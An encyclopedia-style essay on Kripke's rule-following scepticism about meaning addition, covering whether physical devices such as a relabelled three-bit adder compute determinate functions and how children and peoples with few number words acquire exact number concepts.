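Kripke's objection from normativity is that dispositionalism misdescribes the relation between meaning and answers, which he calls "normative, not descriptive". If Omar meant addition by "+", he should answer 125 if he wants to use the sign as he did before. It doesn't follow that he will, since he may be tired or careless.

How serious this is depends on the kind of "should". Some philosophers, including Daniel Whiting, hold that meaning by itself obliges or permits people to use words in certain ways. If so, no description of what Omar would do could fully account for what he means. Others, including Anandi Hattiangadi and Åsa Wikforss, think that meaning determines only which answers are correct, and that whether Omar ought to give a correct one depends on his aims, such as telling the truth. Many commentators attributed the stronger view to Kripke, but according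 to the encyclopedia's notes, he said in a 2021 seminar that he had meant only the weaker, conditional "should".

On the weaker reading, the objection is much harder to escape, because dispositionalists agree that some answers are correct and others aren't. But it adds little to the objection from error. To answer either objection, they have to explain how Omar's dispositions set a standard that his answers can fail to meet. Guardo has more recently defended a dispositional theory that gives up such standards and revises the notion of meaning instead. On his theory, Ruth could no longer call the answer 28 wrong by the standard of what Omar means.

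### A state of its own kind

Perhaps meaning addition is a basic state of mind, one that can't be explained in terms of behaviour, feelings or brain processes. Its nature would simply be that it concerns addition. Kripke calls this proposal desperate because it leaves the state "completely mysterious". He also doubts that a finite state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many sums in a way no one could interpret as quaddition.

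Neither complaint is conclusive. Colin McGinn and Boghossian point out that many respectable things resist explanation in other terms, and that Kripke needs an argument that meaning can't be one of them. Demanding that Omar describe the state without mentioning addition also begs the question, since a sceptic who accepts only facts of other kinds can be expected not to find meaning among them.

Boghossian has since raised a more specific difficulty. If Omar has accepted a rule for "+", he must infer what it requires for 68 and 57. But making an inference is itself following a rule, so he would need to infer what that rule requires too. Alexander Miller replies that after suitable training, Omar simply applies the rule he has accepted, with no further step in between. Miller developed this view in 2024, and holds that such a person's intention to use "+" for addition and not for quaddition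 is a basic fact about him.

Hannah Ginsborg proposes that Omar means addition because he is disposed to give sums and takes each answer to be appropriate to the question. She treats this sense of appropriateness as basic, so it doesn't depend on his following a rule. It distinguishes him from a parrot trained to produce the same sounds. But if it extends no further than his dispositions, both addition and a suitably chosen form of quaddition will fit everything he finds appropriate.

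These views would give Ruth the fact the sceptic demanded, but they would help her less in deciding whether Omar is in the state, since they don't reduce it to anything she could check. She would have to judge from its effects, as people do with many other states of mind, and would have no guidance about which kinds of being can be in it.

### The practice of correction

Kripke proposes a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf, in which he concedes that no fact about Omar makes him mean addition. He compares it with the Scottish philosopher David Hume's treatment of causation, in which Hume accepted a sceptical argument and then tried to make sense of how people talk anyway. Kripke asks when people are entitled to say that Omar means addition and what use it is to them to say so, rather than what makes it true.

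Other people may say that Omar means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases. When he is wrong, his mistakes should look like failed attempts to follow their procedure. Answering 115 to 68+57 suggests that he forgot to carry, while answering 5 suggests that he is doing something else. The practice is useful because people rely on one another's sums. A customer who wants five apples does better with a grocer who adds as she does. Training and correction keep the practice going, and a child whose answers stay bizarre doesn't count as having learned to add.

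Boghossian argues that this position is unstable. Whether it treats "Omar means addition" as false but useful or as having some purpose other than stating a fact, there have to be correct and incorrect occasions for saying it. The sceptic can then ask what makes this the rule for saying it, rather than a quus-like rule that permits the sentence until next Tuesday and forbids it afterwards. An answer would mean that there are facts about rules after all, but without one the position provides no rule for using the sentence. George Wilson thinks that this misreads Kripke. On his reading, the sceptical argument refutes only the view that a speaker first singles out a function without words and then attaches a sign to it, and Omar can still mean addition in a less ambitious sense.

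Another proposal is that Omar means addition because the people around him do. Berg, who has defended a view of this kind elsewhere, notes that it at least offers a criterion of correctness, by which an answer is correct if it agrees with what others say. It also gives a natural account of Omar's missing carry, since other people would correct him. But the community, like Omar, has added only finitely many numbers, and the sceptic can suppose that quaddition departs from addition beyond the largest of them. Boghossian adds that a whole community can be wrong. If everyone mistakes certain cows for horses on dark nights, the animals are still cows. Agreement can explain how people notice one person's mistake, but it doesn't explain why a mistake they all share is a mistake.

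Claudine Verheggen, who builds on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, accepts that meaning requires other people but not that it requires speaking as they do. She holds that a person can have the idea of being mistaken only after interacting with someone else who responds to the same things in the world. Omar needs to have had such interactions, but he and the other person could use "+" for different functions as long as they could understand each other. If she is right, other people help to explain how Omar can mean anything by "+", but Ruth still has to find out whether he means addition.

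## Whether a physical machine computes one function rather than another

Some philosophers have looked to machines to explain what fact makes Omar mean addition by "+". Engineers can know every part of a pocket calculator and how each part acts on the next. If the calculator's mechanism settles which function it computes, perhaps the workings of Omar's brain also settle what he means by "+".

### One adder, two functions

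A small adder might have three wires for each of its two input numbers and three for the result. Each wire carries either a high or a low voltage. Engineers usually read high as 1, low as 0, and each set of three digits as a binary number whose places are worth 4, 2 and 1. Low-high-low is then 010, or 2, and high-low-low is 100, or 4. Three binary digits can represent only the numbers 0 to 7. When a sum is 8 or more, the adder drops the 8, so 5+5 gives 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 8.

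Ruth uses the adder in this way to work out 2+2.

1. She sets both inputs to low-high-low.
2. In the right-hand column, two lows give a low. In the middle column, two highs give a low and a carry. In the left-hand column, two lows and the carry give a high.
3. The output is high-low-low, which she reads as 100, or 4.

Omar uses the same adder but reads every high voltage as 0 and every low one as 1.

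1. He also writes 2 as 010, but for him that is high-low-high, so he sets both inputs to high-low-high.
2. In the right-hand column, two highs give a low and a carry. In the middle column, two lows and the carry give a high. In the left-hand column, two highs give a low and a carry, which the device drops.
3. The output is low-high-low, which he reads as 101, or 5.

Other sums work the same way. Omar sees a 1 wherever Ruth sees a 0, and 111 is 7 in binary, so a pattern that she reads as n is 7−n for him. When he enters x and y, Ruth would say the device adds 7−x and 7−y to get 14−x−y. Omar reads that as 7−(14−x−y), or x+y−7. Modulo 8, subtracting 7 is the same as adding 1, so for Omar the device computes x+y+1.

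Nothing in the device changes when Omar takes it over from Ruth, so its voltages, wiring and the way each part acts on the next don't by themselves settle which of the two functions it computes. The doubt about quaddition concerned sums that nobody had tried, but here both readings would still fit even if Ruth tried all 64 pairs of inputs.

Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, mentions an argument by Putnam for a much stronger claim, that any computational description fits any physical system. The adder example doesn't support this claim. There are 40,320 ways to assign the numbers from 0 to 7 to the eight voltage patterns, and if inputs and outputs use the same assignment, these yield 10,080 different functions. But all of them have the same structure as addition modulo 8. None is multiplication, because 0 times anything is 0, and no pattern on this device gives the same output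 regardless of which pattern it is combined with.

### Breakdown and design

In his 1982 book, Kripke considers the proposal that Omar means addition because he is a machine whose operations embody that function. Kripke asks what "machine" refers to. If it refers to a program, the sceptic can treat the program like any other set of instructions and suggest that Omar has always misread the programming language. If it refers to a physical object, that object can accept only finitely many numbers, because the rest are too long to enter.

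A calculator can also break. When a wire melts or a gear slips, it gives answers that its owner calls wrong because he knows what its designer intended. If the designer had intended the wire to melt, the same calculator would be working correctly. Its behaviour therefore doesn't determine which function it computes, because we have to know the function before we can tell which parts of the behaviour to ignore as malfunctions.

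Kripke developed the point in lectures in 1984, this time speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein. Burgess bases his account on a transcript of one of them. Kripke began with devices that have a fixed amount of storage. Such a device can add numbers of any length if they arrive digit by digit, because it only has to store whether to carry, but it can't multiply numbers of every length, because the intermediate results outgrow any fixed storage. A Turing machine has unlimited storage, but Kripke thought the name misleading because a Turing machine is really a program, and every physical device that runs it will sometimes go wrong and eventually stop.

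Burgess illustrates the consequence with "nultiplication", a counterpart of quaddition that differs from multiplication only for numbers larger than anyone will ever enter. We can't settle that a calculator multiplies by saying that it would give the product if it never malfunctioned, because "malfunctioning", Burgess explains, doesn't name a physical property of the calculator. It means failing to do what the calculator should do, which depends on which program one takes it to be running and on how one matches its physical states to the program. For example, the three-bit adder works perfectly as a device for adding modulo 8 if high stands for 1, but it gives the wrong answer for every sum if high stands for 0.

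People rarely notice this, because a calculator's makers intended it to do something in particular. Kripke instead asked his audience to imagine a device that had just fallen from the sky.

His conclusion is hard to resist when nobody knows anything about the device, but how a device works still seems to be some evidence of which function it computes. A calculator that runs a program for quaddition needs some part that checks whether a number is 57 or more. If engineers take a calculator apart and find nothing that does this, the sceptic has to say that it is a quaddition machine with a missing part. That is possible, but only in the sense that any machine could be a broken version of a different one.

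### Minds as programs

Kripke's main target in these lectures was functionalism, which in its computational form holds that mental states are computational states. Putnam proposed it in the 1960s. An old adding machine carries a 1 by turning a gear and an electronic one by sending a pulse, so carrying can't be the same thing as either process. Functionalists think that adding in one's head is likewise a step in a program that a brain runs but that something else could run too.

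Kripke objects that nothing about the brain settles which program it runs. No human designed the first brain, and most functionalists don't believe a god did. Even a god's intentions would help settle this only if he had revealed them. Burgess writes that without such a revelation the brain is "a piece of meat" that one can regard as running various programs.

Jeff Buechner published a full account of the argument in 2011 and extended it from minds to computers in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018). Computer scientists define a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations. But one can describe any step the machine takes as a normal step in computing one function or as a breakdown in computing another, so the possible functions multiply as the computation goes on. Buechner concludes that unless someone solves this problem,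 we may never know what computers are. He holds that more evidence could not remove this doubt.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual definition of physical computation needs only a small addition to escape Kripke's charge of circularity. Anyone who tries this has to describe a device's normal operating conditions without mentioning the function it computes. Warren faced the same difficulty with sober and drunken answers. The task is easier for calculators, since nobody expects an account of their normal operation to explain what anyone means.

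In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) questions the idea of a machine that computes wrongly. Hardware can fail, as when a wire melts, and programs can contain mistakes, but in his view neither is a distinct kind of computational error. If he is right, a theory of computation doesn't have to explain how a device can compute a function and get it wrong. Kripke can still ask why the melted wire counts as a fault, but that is a question about engineering, and it applies equally to machines that don't compute, such as toasters.

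Many functionalists identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects, without mentioning programs. Pain, for example, is the state that injury tends to cause and that makes people seek help. Kripke thought his argument applied to this version of functionalism too, but Burgess can't see how the gap between an ideal program and an imperfect machine is relevant to it.

### Ross's argument that thought isn't wholly physical

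Kripke's sceptic infers from such considerations that there is no fact about what anyone means. But Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, concludes that there is a fact about what people mean. His argument has two premises.

1. Some thinking, such as adding or drawing a valid inference, is determinate. It has one definite form that excludes every incompatible one.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way.

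So such thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross defends the first premise by asking what it takes to reason validly. Someone who infers "q" from "p" and "if p then q" uses a form of reasoning that never leads from truth to falsehood, whatever p and q may be. If it were indefinite whether he was using this form or another that sometimes fails, his inference would not be valid. Adding is similar. When Omar adds 11 and 11, he is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22 and he had made no mistake. This is true of that single occasion, no matter how many other sums he does.

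Ross supports the second premise with quaddition and similar functions. Whatever a machine does, some function incompatible with addition fits its behaviour equally well. Running the machine forever would not settle which function it computes, because two functions can agree on infinitely many pairs of numbers and differ on the rest, and no machine can do everything it might have done instead. Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross thinks there is a fact, which is that the machine does not add. He says it "adds the way puppets walk", because adding requires one definite form and the machine has none.

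On this view Ruth would gain nothing by examining a calculator's answers or its circuits, since she would know already that it doesn't add.

Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument against several critics. One of them, Peter Dillard, objected that an and-gate, which gives a high output only when both inputs are high, differs physically from an or-gate, which needs only one high input. Feser replies that whether a circuit is an and-gate or a malfunctioning circuit of another kind depends on its designer. The relabelled adder also supports his view. If one reads high as 0 and low as 1, every and-gate becomes an or-gate, even when all the gates are working properly.

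Feser also denies that brain science counts against Ross. Followers of Aristotle and Aquinas have always held that people need their bodies to think, so they can accept that brain injuries disturb thinking. Ross claims only that thinking involves more than what happens in the body.

### Are brains any different from calculators?

One reply to Ross is that people, like machines, may only simulate addition, though well enough for everyday purposes. Ross thinks this reply has unacceptable consequences. If nobody ever reasons in a definite form, no argument is valid, including any argument for the reply. Denying that people add also requires thinking of addition itself, not something like it, and that thought would already be determinate. Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, sees no good reason to accept that logical thinking needs the "pure forms" Ross insists on, and finds the idea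 of them mysterious.

If Ross is right that thought is determinate, one can argue that people add, that people are physical, and therefore that some physical processes are determinate. This reply doesn't deny anything Ross says about thinking, so it avoids the charge of self-defeat. It does deny his second premise, that no physical process is determinate, but his support for that premise is weaker than it looks. He insists that addition is not a list of inputs and outputs. If so, the fact that two functions fit a machine's outputs doesn't show that the machine carries out neither.

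Feser acknowledges that Kripke applied the same considerations to the mind. If they work everywhere, they refute the first premise along with functionalism, so Ross needs a reason to exempt thought alone. Feser finds one in an old distinction between two kinds of sign. A written word has a shape and a chemical composition apart from its meaning, so one can always ask what gives it that meaning. But a concept, he argues, is nothing but a sign of what it is about, so the sceptic cannot reinterpret the concept of addition as a concept of quaddition.

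That may describe concepts well, but it doesn't show that they are immaterial. Someone can agree that Omar's grasp of addition isn't a mark that needs interpreting and still think he has it because of how his brain and surroundings are arranged. Being immaterial wouldn't explain the determinacy either, since we can ask why an immaterial state concerns addition, just as we can with a physical one. If Feser can answer that this is simply the state's nature, a philosopher who thinks the state depends entirely on the brain can give the same answer.

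The comparison with calculators does raise one real problem. A calculator's display means something because people read it. If brains needed readers too, the readers' brains would need further readers, and so on without end. So something must have definite content that nobody gives it. Ross thinks only immaterial thought can have such content, while others have tried to find it in nature.

### Purposes without a designer

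Burgess warns that "function" can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor built it to pump. Burgess thinks evolution creates no such purposes because no agent directs it, so a Darwinian can say only what a natural heart does.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan disagrees. On her theory, a heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped and this explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. A heart that has stopped still has this history, so it is failing at something even though nobody designed it. The theory also covers abilities people learn, and it would give Kripke a standard of malfunction that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

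One objection is that people's past successes in adding, like Omar's record of sums, fit quaddition with a high enough threshold as well as they fit addition. Millikan answers that the threshold plays no part in explaining those successes, because an exception that never arose didn't help anyone survive or learn.

This is a reasonable answer to the sceptic about quaddition, but it works less well when two explanations are equally good. Feser borrows an example from Putnam about a state of a dog's brain that evolved because it helped dogs get meat. The dog would be just as content and well fed with vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted the same. One can say that the state evolved to detect meat or to detect edible things with a certain smell and taste, and its evolutionary history fits both descriptions equally well. Similarly, a history of successful adding might not distinguish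 the function x+y from another that would have served the same needs.

### Leaving the numbers out

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation also relies on functions. It defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to transform certain physical states according to a rule that refers only to differences between the states, not to what they stand for. The three-bit adder has a definite rule of this kind. For instance, it turns a pair of low-high-low patterns into high-low-low. Ruth and Omar disagree only about which numbers the patterns represent, and on Piccinini's view that is not part of the computation.

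The mechanistic account makes computation determinate, but it doesn't help Ruth much. She wanted to know whether something adds numbers, and the account describes which voltage patterns follow which.

A machine's physical structure may not settle which function it computes. The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a device with three levels of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If low and medium both count as 0 and high counts as 1, the device is an and-gate. If low counts as 0 and medium and high both count as 1, it is an or-gate. A mechanist can reply that the rule for all three levels is the real one, or that the parts attached to the device show which differences in voltage matter, though the second reply relies on facts outside the device.

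### What the device is attached to

Shagrir thinks we have to look at what a machine's states represent to tell which function it computes. His best-known example is a group of neurons that controls the eyes. It receives signals that represent how fast the eyes should move and produces signals that represent where they should point. Adding up velocity over time, which mathematicians call integration, gives position. Shagrir holds that the neurons compute integration because the relation between their input and output signals mirrors the relation between velocity and position.

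Suppose an engineer connects the adder to two trays of marbles and a dispenser. Two marbles on a tray send low-high-low to the adder, and an output of high-low-low makes the dispenser release four marbles. When each tray holds two marbles, the dispenser therefore releases four. It would now be perverse to read high as 0, because the signal produced by two marbles would then be read as five. But the engineer could also wire the trays and dispenser with high and low swapped, so that two marbles produce high-low-high and low-high-low releases five. The same adder would then be part of a device that releases five marbles when each tray holds two.

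Swapping the labels on Omar's neurons doesn't change which function his brain computes, because his brain is connected to his eyes and hands. The function depends on how many marbles he picks up after seeing two and then two more, not on how anyone reads his neurons.

Brian Leftow made a related suggestion in reply to Ross, that the brain and its surroundings together may hold information that the brain alone does not. Feser answers that the brain and its surroundings are just a larger machine, and one can still ask whether that machine is adding or is a malfunctioning quaddition machine. He is right that surroundings alone don't settle this, as the trays show, since they never hold more than seven marbles each. But his answer doesn't affect the case of the relabelled adder, because once the trays and the dispenser are in place, anyone can count the marbles to find out whether two and two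 give four or five.

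## Counting, and the number concepts humans share

Most people use numbers far more for counting than for proofs, but the Peano axioms don't mention counting. Someone could learn the axioms, prove 2+2=4 from them and have no idea that two marbles and two more make four marbles. Frege thought that an account of number should explain counting too. Snyder, Samuels and Shapiro (2018), in *Neologicism, Frege’s Constraint, and the Frege-Heck Condition*, call this demand Frege's Constraint. It requires, roughly, that a definition of the numbers have their main uses built into it.

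The philosophers Bob Hale and Crispin Wright try to meet the demand by starting from what they call Hume's Principle. According to this principle, the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs if and only if one can pair off the Fs with the Gs and have nothing left over. If every saucer has one cup on it and there are no other cups, one can tell without counting that there are as many cups as saucers. In second-order logic, the Peano axioms follow from Hume's Principle and suitable definitions. But using second-order logic brings back the doubts about what "every property" covers.

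Wright (2000), in *Neofregean Foundations for Real Analysis*, argues that structuralists get the order of understanding wrong. On their view, a person first understands the number structure and then notices that a row of marbles is arranged like the beginning of it. Wright thinks that children first learn simple arithmetic through its applications, and only then see that the sums have to come out as they do. Samuels and Snyder accept that children count before they do arithmetic, but are very sceptical that this shows what numbers are. Children also learn what a circle is from plates and wheels, but the definition of a circle doesn't mention plates. Ruth can leave the dispute open, because Omar's counting connects his numerals with things she can see too, whichever definition of number is right.

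### A truth of logic about marbles

One can say that there are exactly two Fs without using a numeral. Some x is F, some y is F, x is not y, and every F is either x or y. Logicians shorten this to ∃₂x Fx, and treat "exactly four" in the same way. 2+2=4 then becomes:

If ∃₂x Fx and ∃₂x Gx, and nothing is both F and G, then ∃₄x (Fx or Gx).

The proof is short.

1. Call the two Fs a and b, and the two Gs c and d. Then a is not b, and c is not d.
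2. Neither a nor b is the same thing as c or d, because that thing would be both F and G. So at least four things are F or G.
3. Every F is a or b, and every G is c or d. So no fifth thing is F or G.

The proof doesn't depend on what F and G are, so the sentence is a truth of first-order logic. It holds of marbles, days and sets. If this is what Omar means by 2+2=4, he can't have exchanged the numbers 2 and 7, because no sign in the sentence names a number. He can't be multiplying either, since the matching sentence for 1+1=2 is a truth of logic and the one for 1+1=1 isn't.

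Every correct sum has its own logical truth. The one for 68+57=125 would fill pages but is just as certain, and the corresponding sentence for 68+57=5 is false in any room that contains 68 marbles and 57 coins. These truths settle equations one at a time, but they don't give us addition as a function. The small 2 in ∃₂ is part of an abbreviation, so we can't replace it with a variable and say "for all m and n". The law that the order of adding makes no difference therefore becomes an endless list of separate sentences, and Omar could accept every one he sees without having a view about all numbers.

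Two rules explain the whole list: there are exactly 0 Fs if nothing is F, and there are exactly n+1 Fs if something is F and exactly n other things are F. But these rules help only someone who already understands "for every number n", and the sceptic about "plus" can ask what Omar means by "count".

False equations raise a further difficulty. Suppose 2+2=5 means "if there are two Fs and two Gs and nothing is both, there are exactly five things that are F or G". In a world with only three objects, this would be true simply because there could not be two separate pairs. Refuting it takes at least four objects, and refuting every false equation takes infinitely many. The Peano axioms avoid this problem because they guarantee infinitely many numbers, however many objects the world contains.

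### Number before number words

Psychologists study infants' sense of number by measuring how long they look at things, since infants can't answer questions. In a 2000 experiment by Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke, six-month-olds saw pictures of eight dots until they lost interest, and then looked longer at sixteen dots than at eight. There was no such difference with eight and twelve dots.

Most psychologists explain results like these with an approximate number system, which people share with many other animals. Samuels and Snyder describe its main characteristic as Weber's law, which means that how well it distinguishes two amounts depends on their ratio. Telling 5 objects from 10 is as easy as telling 10 from 20, and telling 2 from 4 is easier than telling 8 from 10, although both pairs differ by two.

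In an influential model, the system works like a beaker that gets one cup of water for each object. A higher level means more objects, and pouring two beakers into a third adds their collections. Two and two then come to about four. But the levels for 10 and 11 are too close to tell apart, so an animal or infant with only this system could not know that 5+5 is 10 and not 11.

There also seems to be a second system, which is precise but works only for up to three or four objects. Some psychologists think it keeps a separate mental record of each object, so an infant who sees two toys forms two records but no representation of the number two. Others think infants directly register the number of toys. Samuels and Snyder warn against confusing a reaction to number with a thought about number. A person's heart rate rises and falls with physical effort without being about effort, and an infant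 may similarly react to a change from two toys to three without thinking about either number.

Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008), in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, doubt that these early abilities lead to the concept of natural numbers. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, replies that they misunderstand what a precursor is. They may both have a point, because an ability can help a child learn arithmetic without being arithmetic itself. Either way, a shared number sense doesn't give people a shared understanding of exact equations beyond the smallest numbers.

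### Learning to count

At about two, children learn to recite the number words in order and to match one word to each object, but they don't yet know what most of the words mean. This shows up when an experimenter asks a child to hand over, say, two cookies or five, a task the psychologist Karen Wynn used in 1992.

At first, when asked for a number of objects, children hand over any number. Between 24 and 30 months, most English-speaking children begin to give one object when asked for one, and a random larger number for every other number word. Six to nine months later they can also give two, then three, and occasionally four. At around three and a half or four, they become able to give any number they can count to, without having to learn five, six and so on one at a time. Psychologists say that these children know the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count gives the number of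 things counted.

Children who haven't reached this point may still answer "how many?" with the last word they said while counting. Samuels and Snyder compare these children to the man in John Searle's thought experiment, who follows written instructions for replying in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Handing over seven cookies when asked is better evidence of understanding, because the child has to know what "seven" requires before there is a set to count.

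Children learn elementary sums later, typically at five or six in the United States. They rely on counting to do them, for example by putting two collections together and counting everything. So for many children, 2+2=4 probably starts out as something like the sentence about Fs and Gs.

Children take longer to see that every number has a successor. Pierina Cheung and colleagues asked children who already knew the cardinal principle whether numbers ever end and whether one can always add to a really big number. Samuels and Snyder report that younger children often said there is a biggest number. Only after age six could children both name the next number for the number words they knew and say that every number has a next one. A five-year-old may therefore know that 2+2=4 but still believe there is a biggest number.

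### Carey's theory

The American psychologist Susan Carey has the best-known explanation of how children get from three or four to the rest of the numbers.

1. A child learns the list "one, two, three" and so on as a string of words whose order is all she knows about them.
2. She connects each of the first few words with a mental model of a small collection. "Two" goes with a model of two individuals, and applies to any collection that she can pair off with it.
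3. She notices that, for the words she understands, going one word further in the list goes with having one more object. She concludes that the rest of the list works in the same way.

Carey calls this bootstrapping. She holds that it gives children thoughts they could not have before, because none of the systems they start with can represent exactly seven things. If she is right, a two-year-old who says "seven" lacks the concept as well as the word's definition.

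The American philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that anyone could learn a richer set of concepts in this way, because a learner must be able to state a hypothesis before she can confirm it. Pantsar (2021), in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, explains how this objection applies to step 3, which seems to require that the child already have the idea of one more. He also gives the philosopher Jacob Beck's answer. In step 2 the child's mind pairs objects with the members of a mental model, without her having a belief about the pairing. By step 3 she has already learned that the first four words differ by one object each, and she can extend that.

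Carey also claimed that a child who has made the step can in principle represent any positive whole number. Cheung's results cast doubt on this claim, and in 2019 Carey and David Barner wrote that children are about five and a half when they understand that numbers never end, a year or two after they learn the cardinal principle. Samuels and Snyder point out that children could draw either of two conclusions from the same experience. One is that every number word has a next one, which stands for one more. The other is that *if* a number word has a next one, it stands for one more. Both explain why a child who can count to ten hands over seven cookies correctly, but only the first implies that the numbers go on forever. Samuels and Snyder add that the first is false of actual languages, because the rules for forming number words run out somewhere. Children who used it to conclude that numbers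 never end would therefore have relied on a mistake about words.

### The twin who starts again after nine

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, the psychologists Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) raise a more basic objection. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can count to nine and know what the first three words mean. Both conclude that each word stands for one more than the word before it. Fran goes on to learn "ten" and "eleven". Jan's parent teaches her to say "none" after "nine" and then start again at "one", so she says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven or twenty-one.

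Whenever someone puts another cookie on the plate, Jan moves on by one word, as her conclusion requires. But her numbers repeat in a cycle of ten, so after the tenth she returns to the first. Rips and his co-authors see the problem as that "the next word" means nothing to the twins beyond the words they have memorised. Dedekind's axioms would rule out Jan's system, but a child who had worked them out would no longer need Carey's step 3.

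They think this problem differs from Kripke's because the twins have no rule for what comes after nine, rather than two rules to choose between.

The philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2008) reply in *How to learn the natural numbers* that the story misdescribes what the twins know at the start. The twins mean two by "two", not "two, or twelve, or twenty-two", so they can't later apply the word to twelve cookies without changing its meaning. A child's behaviour so far fits the odd meaning too, but it also fits the suggestion that by "cat" she means cats everywhere except in Australia, where she means chickens, and nobody thinks that this prevents children from learning the word "cat".

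Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, answer that small children revise the meanings of words all the time. A child may at first use "shoe" only for shoes that nobody is wearing. Rips and his colleagues also change the example so that "one" to "nine" keep their normal meanings. Jan now learns that "ten" comes after both "nine" and "nineteen", so the word stands for ten, twenty, thirty and so on, and "eleven" stands for eleven, twenty-one, thirty-one and so on. Each word still stands for one more than whichever word comes just before it. Jan and Fran would agree about every sum up to nineteen and first disagree about 10+10, which for Jan is ten.

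Real children do have such ideas. Rips and colleagues quote a 1991 interview with a child aged six years and two months, who said that the numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number, "but there isn't".

Their objection seems right about the number system as a whole. Counting cookies to nine, or even ninety-nine, doesn't show a child that the numbers never end or loop, and the children in Cheung's study took years to learn this. The objection is less convincing about particular numbers. Margolis and Laurence observe that a person can have the concepts of three and seven without the concept of a prime number, and likewise without the general concept of a natural number. If so, Jan could have understood "two" and "four" before her parent began to interfere.

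Something must still explain why nearly all children in counting societies end up like Fran. Looking at objects doesn't explain it, because a child might reasonably think that one eventually runs out of things to add. Rips and colleagues mention written numerals and direct teaching as possible sources. Researchers have also built a computer model that, given certain assumptions, learns the ordinary system even though it considers systems like Jan's. This shows that such learning is possible, though children may learn differently.

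Pantsar agrees with Beck that every theory of learning from examples has to deal with deviant continuations, but he thinks numbers are a harder case than most. The approximate number system makes large numbers seem closer together than small ones, so a child who relied on it might form concepts in which the steps between numbers shrink as the numbers grow. He argues that children settle on equal steps because of the culture they grow up in, with its counting games and numerals.

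### People with few number words

If exact numbers depend on a list of words, adults who never learned such a list should have trouble with them. The behavioural scientist Peter Gordon tested this in the early 1990s with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people. His 2004 paper, *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, described their way of counting as "one-two-many". American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?* reports that he asked them to match numbers of batteries, nuts, sweets and drawn lines. Their accuracy dropped sharply above three, and the spread of their answers grew in proportion to the number, as expected if they were estimating with the approximate number system.

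*Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) reported that the Pirahã don't even have a word for one. The researchers asked speakers to describe different numbers of objects, such as spools of thread. According to MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, speakers used the supposed word for "one" only for a single object when that object came first, but they also used it for six, five and four when the researchers started with ten objects and worked down. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few".

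Frank and colleagues also found that the Pirahã could match larger collections exactly when they didn't have to remember or mentally rearrange them. They concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact amounts, and that people can understand exact equality without them. That would help Hale and Wright, because Hume's Principle requires only pairing things off. But when other researchers repeated the matching task, the Pirahã again failed to match more than three objects consistently, even with nothing to remember or rearrange. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews the three studies, concludes that language is fundamental to recognising exact quantities above three. The Pirahã had difficulty across the studies when they had to remember a quantity, but the results conflict on whether they can exactly match more than three objects that they can see.

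The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have words for numbers up to about five. Pica and colleagues report in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) that the Mundurukú could compare and add approximate numbers far larger than any they could name, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. According to *American Scientist*, they seem to have estimated the answers to subtraction problems, while a French comparison group calculated them exactly. So they would probably agree that two and two make four, and that forty and forty make more than sixty, but an exact sum for forty and forty would mean nothing to them.

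The Pirahã and the Mundurukú differ from English speakers in many ways besides vocabulary, so in 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, signed or spoken, and communicated with their own gestures. These adults used money and lived among people who count, but this was evidently not enough to make them consistently exact with larger numbers. When they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, the number of fingers was often only roughly right above three, and they didn't always match larger collections correctly.

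Adults among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, differ in how high they can count, so researchers can compare people within one culture. Pitt (2022) gave 30 of them a matching task and estimated when each person switched from matching exactly to approximating. No one matched exactly beyond the highest number they could count to. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the task went up to about 25 objects, and quotes Edward Gibson, one of the researchers, who calls the finding the clearest evidence so far that number words help people represent exact amounts above four.

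This is stronger evidence than a comparison between peoples. Still, the researchers didn't teach anyone new number words, so people who can count further may also have had more practice with exact amounts in other ways. In *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?* (2025), Rivière, Jones and colleagues still described the role of language in number concepts as hotly debated. They cite the Mundurukú results as support for number concepts that don't depend on language, which fits the Mundurukú's approximate abilities. But Pica and colleagues themselves attribute exact counting to language, which fits the failures at exact arithmetic.

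### How much people share

People who have learned to count agree on far more than that 2+2=4. They will fetch four chairs for two couples, accept a recount when their answers differ, and use one another's totals without checking them. If Jan kept to her system, she would discover that it differs from other people's as soon as she tried to buy twenty cookies. This agreement covers the numbers people actually reach, and it rules out their using clock arithmetic, multiplication, or any form of quaddition that differs from addition within that range.

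The number concepts people share don't include everything that logicians require of the natural numbers. Many five-year-olds think that the numbers stop, and few of the untrained students who saw the picture proof about odd numbers firmly ruled out an exception among very large numbers. People can also share these concepts even if they acquired them differently and do sums differently. Adults still count as meaning the same thing by "2+2=4" as their children and neighbours do, without having to show that they understand mathematical induction.

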